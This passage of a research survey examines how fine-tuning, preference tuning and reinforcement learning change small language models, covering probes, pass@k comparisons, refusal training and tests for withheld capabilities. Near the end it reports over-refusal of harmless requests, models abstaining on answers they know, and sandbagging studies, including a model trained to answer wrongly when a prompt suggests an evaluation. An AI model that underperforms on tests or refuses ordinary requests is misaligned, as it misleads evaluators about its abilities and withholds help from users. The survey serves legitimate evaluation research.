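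Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers often had a d′ near or below zero. Tuning lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A fall of this size from a d′ of zero would reduce A from 50% to about 40%. The average decline was similar over three wordings of the prompt (0.29), but d′ fell with all three in only eight of the 18 comparisons. Where intermediate checkpoints existed, most of the decline came with SFT.

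The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled texts, while the models had to answer without any. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the probes' success doesn't show that the models had learned what AI writing looks like. Most models improved when given 16 labelled examples in the prompt, but the tuned model remained less sensitive than its base model in all five direct comparisons.

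Tuning had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table shows d′ for separating true statements from false ones. The highest possible d′ is 4.54.

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | After SFT | Final model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
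| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |

Every base model's internal states contained the right answer, but four of the six base models used it poorly or not at all. The Gemma results are less certain because those base models rarely answered "True" or "False". For OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock also trained a probe on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones, where it ranked true statements below false ones. This suggests that the base models represented whether the city and country belong together, and they may have answered on that basis, regardless of the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

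Laubrock used activation patching to find where the repair had taken effect. When he copied the SFT model's states for the words after the statement into the middle of the base model, both OLMo 2 and Apertus answered about as well as after SFT. The two models differed earlier in the network. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's own states after layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so SFT had changed how the model represents a negated sentence. In Apertus, such a copy never transferred more than 23%. Tuning can therefore change how a model represents a text as well as how it uses that representation to answer.

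Part of a hybrid's decline may come from combining two different models. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT model −0.04, but a hybrid with the SFT model's first eight layers and the base model's remaining layers scored −0.50, worse than both. Stitching can still show that the early layers are able to produce a decline.

### A training study with 2,000 judgments

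The SFT data may explain why tuning helped with one task and hurt the other. OLMo 2's data included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but Laubrock found no requests to judge who had written a text. To test this, Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data. For some versions, the training data also included about 2,000 judgments of German news texts, labelled correctly or at random. The table gives the average d′ of three runs.

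| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on the correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of news and textbook summaries but made its judgments of chat messages worse than chance. The model still contained the information needed to judge chats, since a new probe could separate AI-written chats from human-written ones almost as well as before training (1.32 compared with 1.42). Its judgments of chats got worse because some signs of AI authorship in news are signs of human authorship in chats. A probe trained on news in the untuned base model also ranked the chats in the wrong order. Its scores for individual chats correlated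 at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels.

Training seems to have drawn on features that the base model already had. Two thousand examples could have taught the model to recognise AI writing from scratch, as they could teach a word-counting classifier, but classifiers that used only the words or letters of the news texts predicted the model's answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43.

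The study shows that a little training data can shift an answer in a helpful or harmful direction while the model retains the underlying information. It doesn't explain the decline after OLMo 2's official SFT, because the version without added judgments did not reproduce that decline. The study used only SFT, so training on preference pairs might have different effects.

### Recall from the prompt

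Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar timing in a different task. Their prompts assigned a one-word task to each of several names, added distracting text and then asked for the task assigned to one name. The OLMo 2 7B base model failed on 194 of 400 such prompts. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after the final reinforcement learning, so 93% of the total improvement came with SFT.

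A probe's accuracy on the same task rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at SFT and then levelled off. The information therefore became easier to read as the model's answers improved, whereas on the negated statements the probe was perfect from the start. SFT may have improved the information itself or only put it in a form that a simple classifier can read.

Researchers have to train a new probe for each checkpoint before concluding that the model has lost information. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed Olmo 3 7B through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4% on later checkpoints, but new probes trained on those checkpoints reached 79.2%, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe.

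Their results for Pythia, a family of base models, suggest that very small models may have less hidden information to recover. At the end of pretraining, probes on the models with 160 and 410 million parameters were about as accurate as guessing among the tasks in the prompt (16.7%). From 1 billion parameters up, they reached 65–71%. A failed probe can't prove that information is missing, but an intervention on the 1.4-billion-parameter model gives some support for this difference. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state towards the probe's answer, the model's accuracy rose from 32.3% to 75.3%.

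### Tuning's share in a single response

The studies so far average over many prompts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much tuning contributes to a model's response to one prompt. At every layer, they give the tuned model's current state to the corresponding layer of the base model as well. The base layer's output is the pretraining part, and the difference between the two layers' outputs is the tuning part. They add up each part over all layers for the last token of the prompt, which gives two vectors, P and F. The tuning contribution is

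TuCo = |F| / (|P| + |F|)

where |F| is the sum of the absolute values in F. The result lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.1 means that the tuning part is one-ninth the size of the pretraining part.

In nine tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, TuCo was usually higher for chats than for excerpts of web text. In eight of them, a random chat had a higher value than a random web excerpt at least 89% of the time. In the ninth, a Zephyr model based on Gemma 7B, the figure was 63%.

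Nuti and colleagues also made the tuning part up to 25% stronger or weaker while the model ran. With it 25% stronger, Llama 2 13B agreed with statements of Christian belief 24% more. Choosing the best strength for each MMLU subject improved accuracy by an average of 1.0 to 2.7%, depending on the model. Tuning can therefore be slightly too strong or too weak for a particular subject, even when the model has the relevant knowledge.

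A high TuCo doesn't mean that tuning improved the response or even changed it. Part of F may point in a direction that has little effect on the next token. A low value is ambiguous too, because changes in different layers can cancel when added together. The measure also treats SFT and preference tuning as one change, though a researcher with an SFT checkpoint could isolate preference tuning by using that checkpoint in place of the base model.

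### Reasoning steps in base models

Training a model to reason at length often produces much larger gains than ordinary preference tuning, so it is a good test of whether later training adds anything new. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild these gains inside base models, using nine pairs of base and reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

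For each reasoning model, they sorted the sentences of its solutions into 5 to 15 groups, based on the model's internal state at each sentence. The groups corresponded to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each group, they then trained a vector that makes the base model take that kind of step when added to its internal state. In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, the reasoning model's internal state determines which vector to add.

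The researchers measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage the hybrid recovered:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap. On three sets of mathematics problems, hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained only with reinforcement learning, although they steered only 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, the average was 11%. Hybrids recovered essentially none of the gap for the 1.5B and 8B models in this group, and 15–20% for the 14B and 32B models.

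Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning is well supported, since a dozen or so vectors can't contain solutions to hundreds of problems. But the hybrid relies on the finished reasoning model at every token, and the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce that model's output. Choosing when to use a step may therefore include much of the skill of solving the problem.

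The second half is less certain, because a low share could mean that the imitating models learned new kinds of step, or only that they learned a writing style that a few vectors can't reproduce. Luo and colleagues found that small models pick up the style of R1's traces before they benefit from the substance, so the style explanation is plausible at 1.5B parameters.

The contrast between the two training methods held between models of the same size, at both 1.5B and 32B, so the size of the base model can't explain it. But the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, not the answers people prefer, so the 76% describes RLVR rather than preference tuning. If the base models have most of these reasoning steps, they should also solve some of the same problems unaided, given enough attempts.

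## Repeated sampling and the reach of base and tuned models

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each question. This can badly understate the ability of a base model, which spreads its probability over many continuations, only some of which are correct. A model that solves a problem in one try out of ten usually scores zero on it, just like a model that can't solve it. An evaluator can tell the two apart by sampling many answers.

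### Pass@k and crossing curves

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If every try succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard estimator:

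pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain neither correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula gives 67%. This shortcut is too low on average, whereas the estimator is unbiased. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is either 1 or 0, so a pass@k curve is noisiest where k is largest.

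The ranking of two models by the average share of problems solved can reverse as k, the number of tries per problem, grows. Suppose that a base model solves 80% of problems with probability 0.1 per try and never solves the others, while a tuned model solves 60% with probability 0.8 per try and never solves the rest. With one try, the base model averages 8% and the tuned model 48%, but as k grows, their averages approach 80% and 60%.

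| Tries per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 59.9% |
| 16 | 65.2% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 79.9% | 60.0% |

The base model overtakes the tuned model at the fourteenth try. If the base model can solve every problem the tuned model can, then tuning has made three-quarters of the problems the base model can solve much easier, and has stopped the tuned model from solving the other quarter. The curves alone can't show whether the tuned model has lost the ability to solve those problems or still has it but doesn't use it.

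### The dispute over verified rewards

Yue and colleagues found crossing curves like these in real models. Their work started a dispute about RLVR, which rewards verified answers rather than human preferences. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and questions about images, before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one try, but the starting models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

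They also followed one training run on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held out. The run used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

| Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
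| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, with little loss of reach. The next 300 steps raised the score with one try by 3.2 points but lowered the score with 256 tries by 4.4 points. Reach fell even on the training problems. This wouldn't happen under the ideal solution of the training objective, so shared parameters are a likely cause.

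Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can reach. On AIME 2024, a trained 7B model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. But the losses after short training were small. Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried on Qwen2.5-7B finished slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the held-out problems. Distillation gave a clearer gain, and a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model at every k they tested.

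All of these models have at least 7B parameters, but Yue and colleagues cite an earlier, limited experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B in which pass@k on GSM8K fell quickly during training and did not recover.

### Longer training at 1.5 billion parameters

One reply to these results was that the training had been too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (2025) describes a 1.5B model trained for much longer and on more varied tasks, and argues that it solved problems its starting model could not. The starting model was not strictly a base model, since it had already been trained on R1's reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training from the same starting model produced gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

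In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom helped develop ProRL, compared the second version of ProRL with its starting model question by question. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question, depending on the benchmark. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model missed, but missed 175 that the starting model solved. For mathematics questions alone, those counts were 9 and 62.

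The results varied greatly by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions in one try and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 tries. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one try and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 tries ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, including one with larger graphs to colour, the first version of ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of tries. Prolonged training did enable the model to solve some new problems, mostly outside mathematics, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

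Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in n tries on average, n tries will include a success only about 63% of the time, so even two batches of answers from the same model would disagree about which questions were solved. But chance disagreements should be about equal in both directions, and 48 against 175 is far too lopsided for that. The evidence is weaker for OLMo 2 1B, which gained 83 mathematics questions and lost 104 at 256 tries, a difference that could easily be chance. Newly solved questions also made up 10% of the trained model's successes, compared with 2% for ProRL.

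Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. SFT maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one try per question (40.8% against 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 tries (66.9% against 55.2%).

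### New results below three billion parameters

In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 120 contest problems before and after training with a variant of GRPO, and found a small crossing between the two repeated-sampling curves.

| Contest problems solved (%) | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries |
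| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B before training | 8.0 | 25.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B after training | 10.4 | 27.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 14.4 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 22.9 | 45.2 | 64.2 |

After training, the 1.7B model solved three or four fewer problems at 256 tries, a result that comes from a single trained checkpoint. The loss also depends on the prompt. When Dilkes and colleagues added general advice to the problems, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry, the untrained 1.7B model reached 54.4%.

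The 4B model's curves do not cross, but this may be because of the 4,096-token limit on answers. Before training, 21.6% of its answers exceeded the limit, compared with 1.2% afterwards. The benefit of finishing more answers within the limit could have hidden a loss of reach. A comparison at equal k is therefore fair only if the length limit doesn't favour either model.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 29 individual GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When sampled repeatedly, the original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. It already succeeded on 23.5% of single tries at these problems, so this result is not very surprising and provides little evidence about problems it almost never solves.

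In a related 1.5B assistant, much of the early gain came from formatting. A short run raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Longer training improved the model's mathematics as well as its formatting, but Du and colleagues' test of 64 tries doesn't show whether the original model could already have produced the additional correct answers with repeated sampling.

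### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An automatic check of the final answer gives full credit to a lucky guess, and lucky guesses become more likely as the number of samples, k, grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would have a 23% chance of hitting the correct answer at least once in 256 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024. A model's guesses aren't uniform, so its chance could be much higher or lower.

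Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose counting an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", or written-out reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using an 8B model to judge each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

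They also prove that, under simple assumptions, rewarding only the final answer makes sound reasoning more common. This is another case of the covariance rule, since sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. The proof doesn't show that RLVR creates sound reasoning where the base model had none. The trained model could lead at 1,024 tries only because the base model produces sound solutions less than once in that many tries.

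Yue and colleagues had already checked some reasoning by hand. Of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model answered correctly, 24 had at least one response with correct reasoning. The trained model's count was similar, at 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. The researchers also found the same crossing on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

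Even checking solutions by hand is difficult. One of the base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues present as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. Because the method is sound but the arithmetic is wrong, a checker could reasonably accept or reject this solution, and a curve at large k can depend on many such decisions.

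Benchmark contamination can also make a base model's reasoning look stronger than it is. If the model saw a contest problem and its answer during pretraining, it may recall the answer after enough tries. Wen and colleagues found the clearest advantage for RLVR on AIME 2025, which appeared after their base model's training data ended. On the older MATH-500 and AMC 2023 tests, the base model solved most problems within a few tries, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had memorised the answers. On Minerva, RLVR produced no gain on the stricter measure.

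The 32B comparison may not hold for small models. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) covers small models and reports that "CoT-Pass@1" rose from 0.33 to 0.64 after training that rewarded individual steps. Despite its name, that score measures only whether the final answer is correct, with one try per question.

### Building new procedures from known steps

Artificial tasks avoid contamination and guessing, because researchers know what the model has seen and can check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a network of about 40 million parameters to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens.

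Before this training, the network solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 tries, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards, it solved problems of the hardest kinds within 16 tries. It had learned to merge rules and apply them in one step. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a". It learned few of these shortcuts when its pretraining data contained the same rules but seldom applied several reductions in a row.

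The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B on a task of simplifying logic circuits. Its SFT version rarely solved problems that were too long to finish step by step, even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved within 16 tries 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly used a shortcut that the training had neither demonstrated nor required.

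These are strong examples of reinforcement learning making new solutions reachable, but the solutions are new only in a limited sense. The harder problems were out of reach because the ordinary solution didn't fit the length limit. With a longer limit, the original models might have solved many of them one step at a time.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested what the starting model must contribute, using three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task combined two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. After SFT, every model in the table performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Qu varied the number of examples of combined operations in the SFT data, then gave each model the same GRPO training.

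| Pass@64 before / after GRPO (%) | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No combined examples | 0 / 0 | 0 / 50.0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100 combined examples | 18.0 / 48.2 | 63.3 / 99.1 | 7.3 / 32.2 |
| 300 combined examples | 89.3 / 100 | 98.7 / 99.8 | 53.3 / 97.1 |

With no combined examples, both Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, none is better than average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Gemma improved despite also starting at zero on the test. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to learn from.

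A few successes in training therefore let these models solve many test problems that they had previously failed to solve in 64 tries. Yue and colleagues found the opposite, but the tasks differ. All of Qu's problems use one short procedure, so a success on one helps with the rest, whereas contest problems need many different ideas, and getting better at one may help little with another.

### A day of training on one GPU

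Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, tested how much reinforcement learning can do on a very small budget. They trained five models of 0.6 to 1.5 billion parameters for up to 24 hours on a single GPU, at a cost of about $7 each. They used GRPO with LoRA adapters of three sizes and 7,000 reasoning problems. The table gives the results on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Before / after training (%) | 1 try | 16 tries |
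| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 28.9 / 40.0 | 62.5 / 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 3.8 / 4.8 | 13.3 / 20.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.4 / 8.5 | 36.7 / 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 2.5 / 2.5 | 16.7 / 16.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 / 1.0 | 13.3 / 13.3 |

Only DeepScaleR improved clearly. It had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics, which was much more expensive than the new training. Part of its gain may come from learning to finish within 3,584 tokens, a much shorter limit than in its earlier training. Khan and colleagues suspect that it mostly adapted to the reward rather than learning new reasoning.

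The last two rows, for Qwen2.5 Instruct and Llama, are poor evidence that the training had no effect. Both models improved on the easier MATH-500, but their scores on all three contests changed by no more than 0.1 points. Even an unchanged model's scores would normally vary more than that between two sets of samples, so the final test may have run without the trained adapters.

Khan and colleagues suggest that a large gap between pass@1 and pass@16 is a sign that reinforcement learning will work, because there are many rare successes to reinforce. DeepScaleR fits this pattern, but Qwen3-0.6B had a gap of 27 points and did not improve. With the largest adapters, its accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed during training. Reinforcement learning on a small budget seems to require that the model can already reach some correct answers, but this doesn't guarantee that a small model will learn from them.

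### What this implies for preference tuning

All of these experiments used verified rewards. Published pass@k comparisons before and after DPO or RLHF seem much rarer. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives pass@k curves on GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, but the curves compare ordinary DPO with a variant rather than with the model before tuning. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues cite the RLVR results to motivate their work on preferences and illustrate the idea with a diagram, not measured curves.

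Preference tuning can be expected to resemble RLVR somewhat, because RLHF and DPO share RLVR's basic objective and the loss of output variety after preference tuning should also make extra tries less useful. Lost variety is only part of the explanation, though. When Yue and colleagues made their trained model's output as random as the base model's, its pass@k rose slightly but stayed below the base model's. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns of weight change after DPO and GRPO, but that is only indirect evidence about which problems a model can solve.

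Preference tuning could reduce reach more than RLVR does, because human preferences don't always favour correct answers. But when a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, as in much of the data for Olmo 3, DPO could extend a small model's reach in the way distillation does. The RLVR results are therefore a reason to test for crossing curves after preference tuning, but they don't show how large the effect will be. The released SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B would allow a direct test with the same prompts and 256 or more tries.

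Assistants recall facts every day, which makes factual recall a more relevant test than contest mathematics. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning gave models a large advantage on three sets of factual questions with up to 64 tries per question, but that the gap narrowed as the number of tries approached 256. This suggests that the training mostly made facts already stored in the models easier to recall. This study also tests reinforcement learning, so it doesn't establish what DPO does.

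### Whether a rare success is a capability

If a model finds a correct answer once in a thousand tries, the answer is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A programmer with a good set of tests can run the model a thousand times and keep the program that passes. A person asking for medical advice has no such test, and taking the most common answer wouldn't help, because the correct one is so rare. A thousand answers of 2,000 tokens each would also take two million tokens, which is a lot for a model running on a phone.

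A rare success has almost no value in ordinary use, but for a developer it is sometimes a good sign of what further training could achieve. Qu's Gemma model had solved only 6 of 2,000 training problems, yet reinforcement learning built on those successes, and the model then solved an average of 48% of new problems in a single try.

A claim about what a model can do with repeated sampling should specify both the number of tries and how the answers are checked. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate on that problem is probably below 0.3%, but it may not be zero.

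## Tests for withheld capabilities

Repeated sampling can show whether a model can answer a question only if the model attempts an answer in some samples. People often describe a model that always declines as hiding an ability, but they also use "hiding" for situations that require very different things of a model.

Learned refusal requires the least of a model. Tuning links certain requests to replies such as "I can't help with that" or "I don't know", so the model doesn't need a goal or any idea that it is being tested. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, requires much more, because the model has to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, and know enough to choose wrong answers that look like honest mistakes.

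A tuned model can also appear to lack an ability because the prompt no longer suits it. Qwen3-8B's assistant version, for example, seemed worse at GSM8K than its base model until the prompt included worked examples. Evaluators should rule out this explanation before they call an ability withheld.

### Refusals and "I don't know"

Even a very small model can learn to refuse. *slm-125m-dpo*, by the developer prajwal55, describes a 125-million-parameter model that answers legal and financial questions about a passage. Its SFT data contained 8,000 examples of answering and none of declining, so it invented an answer whenever the passage didn't contain one. The developer then used DPO on 1,210 preference pairs to teach it to decline instead.

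| 125M model | After SFT | One pass of DPO | Two passes of DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 0% | 60.3% | 66.1% |
| Answerable questions declined | 0% | 26.3% | 34.7% |
| Word overlap with correct answers (0 to 1) | 0.590 | 0.456 | 0.400 |
| Exactly correct answers | 11.4% | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The second pass did more harm than good. The model declined about seven more of the 121 unanswerable questions, but its rate of wrong refusals rose by 8.4 points.

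The lower scores on answerable questions come largely from the refusals. If a refusal scores about zero, declining a random 26.3% of the questions would lower the overlap score from 0.590 to 0.435, and the actual score was slightly higher. The same calculation gives 8.4% for exactly correct answers, but the actual figure was 6.6%, so some of the answers the model still gave probably got worse too.

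This is one developer's run on one model, and the developer calls the result unusable. The result also depended on β: the model never refused when β was 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.1. PPO had no effect on refusals either, because it can only reinforce answers the model already produces, and the SFT model never refused.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives two reasons why "I don't know" training spreads to questions a model can answer. The model may treat two questions as similar even though the training data label one as known and the other as unknown. It may also learn an answer during training while the data still give "I don't know" as the correct response. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) adds that such training can also have the opposite problem and leave a model that makes things up.

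A controlled study of safety refusals provides stronger evidence. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and changed only the replies, which contained a stock refusal, a reason for refusing, or both. They then asked the models harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B declined to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on refusals with reasons, but gave instructions after training on the reasons alone.

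| Training replies contained | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless questions answered | Llama 3.1 8B, average of six ability tests | Mistral 7B, harmless questions answered | Mistral 7B, average of six ability tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal and reason | 40% | 54.1 | 52% | 47.1 |
| Refusal only | 46% | 53.9 | 55% | 46.2 |
| Reason only | 65% | 53.3 | 76% | 47.7 |

Leaving out the stock refusal raised the share of harmless questions answered by about 25 points in both models, while average scores on ability tests changed by less than one point. On two tests of harmful requests, none of these versions complied more than 6% of the time. An evaluator can therefore learn very little from the refusals about what the models can do. Kim and Kim used SFT, so their results show that the wording of refusals can change how often a model answers, but not whether DPO on the same texts would have the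 same effect.

Released models of similar size refuse at very different rates. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that Mistral 7B refused 0.04% of the harmless requests in one benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B 0.8%, Llama 3 8B 11.1% and Airavata 7B, an Indian model, 40.7%. They conclude that a model's family matters more than its size. The Llama results fit this less well, since the rate fell to 3.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3% in Llama 3.3 70B. Few results cover models below 3 billion parameters, but *aiXamine* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 1B refused harmless requests more often than the 3B version.

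An evaluator can check whether a model is able to answer a question it refused by asking again and forbidding a refusal. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with factual questions in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, changing the system prompt to require an answer. Their smallest model had 12 billion parameters, but the method would work equally well on the biographies that Olmo 3 7B declined after DPO.

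When models are forced to answer, some of their correct answers are lucky guesses. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment on two-option questions that models had answered with "Unknown". When the researchers removed that option, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If the models knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they had withheld a known answer on about 32% of the questions, because 32% plus half of the other 68% is 66%.

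The researchers also asked the models why they had abstained. In at least 94.6% of cases, the stated reason was that the question was unanswerable. Asking a model why it abstained is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

### Deliberate underperformance

Much of the early evidence for sandbagging comes from models that had instructions or an incentive to do badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one study in which researchers used the system prompt to tell a model to answer questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly. In another, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The first study mainly tests whether a model follows instructions. The second is closer to a test of sandbagging, although the researchers supplied the motive.

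Small models are not very good at underperforming, even when told to. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) borrowed a test that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 10% of ten-option questions right by guessing. A much lower score suggests the person can recognise right answers and is avoiding them. Cacioli gave three assistants 500 questions in each of four subjects. The table gives the economics results.

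| Correct answers (%) | Asked normally | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi 3.5 mini (3.8B) | 52.2 | 51.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 | 54.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2 | 30.0 | 24.7 |

No model's accuracy fell below 10% in any subject when it was told to underperform. Phi and Qwen mostly ignored the instruction and repeated 61–89% of their normal answers, depending on the subject. Llama 3 scored lower, but it did so by choosing option E or F 58% of the time, regardless of the question. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 points.

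Phi and Qwen could give wrong answers on purpose when given instructions on how to do so. This takes less knowledge than it seems to, because a model only has to identify one clearly wrong option out of ten. A score far below chance shows that a model has some information about the options, but not that it could have picked the right one.

Training can make sandbagging more convincing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-1.5B for wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation and for right answers otherwise. After training, the model got 85% of school science questions right with ordinary prompts and 4% with prompts that mentioned an evaluation. The test prompts used new wording, so the model hadn't just memorised a phrase.

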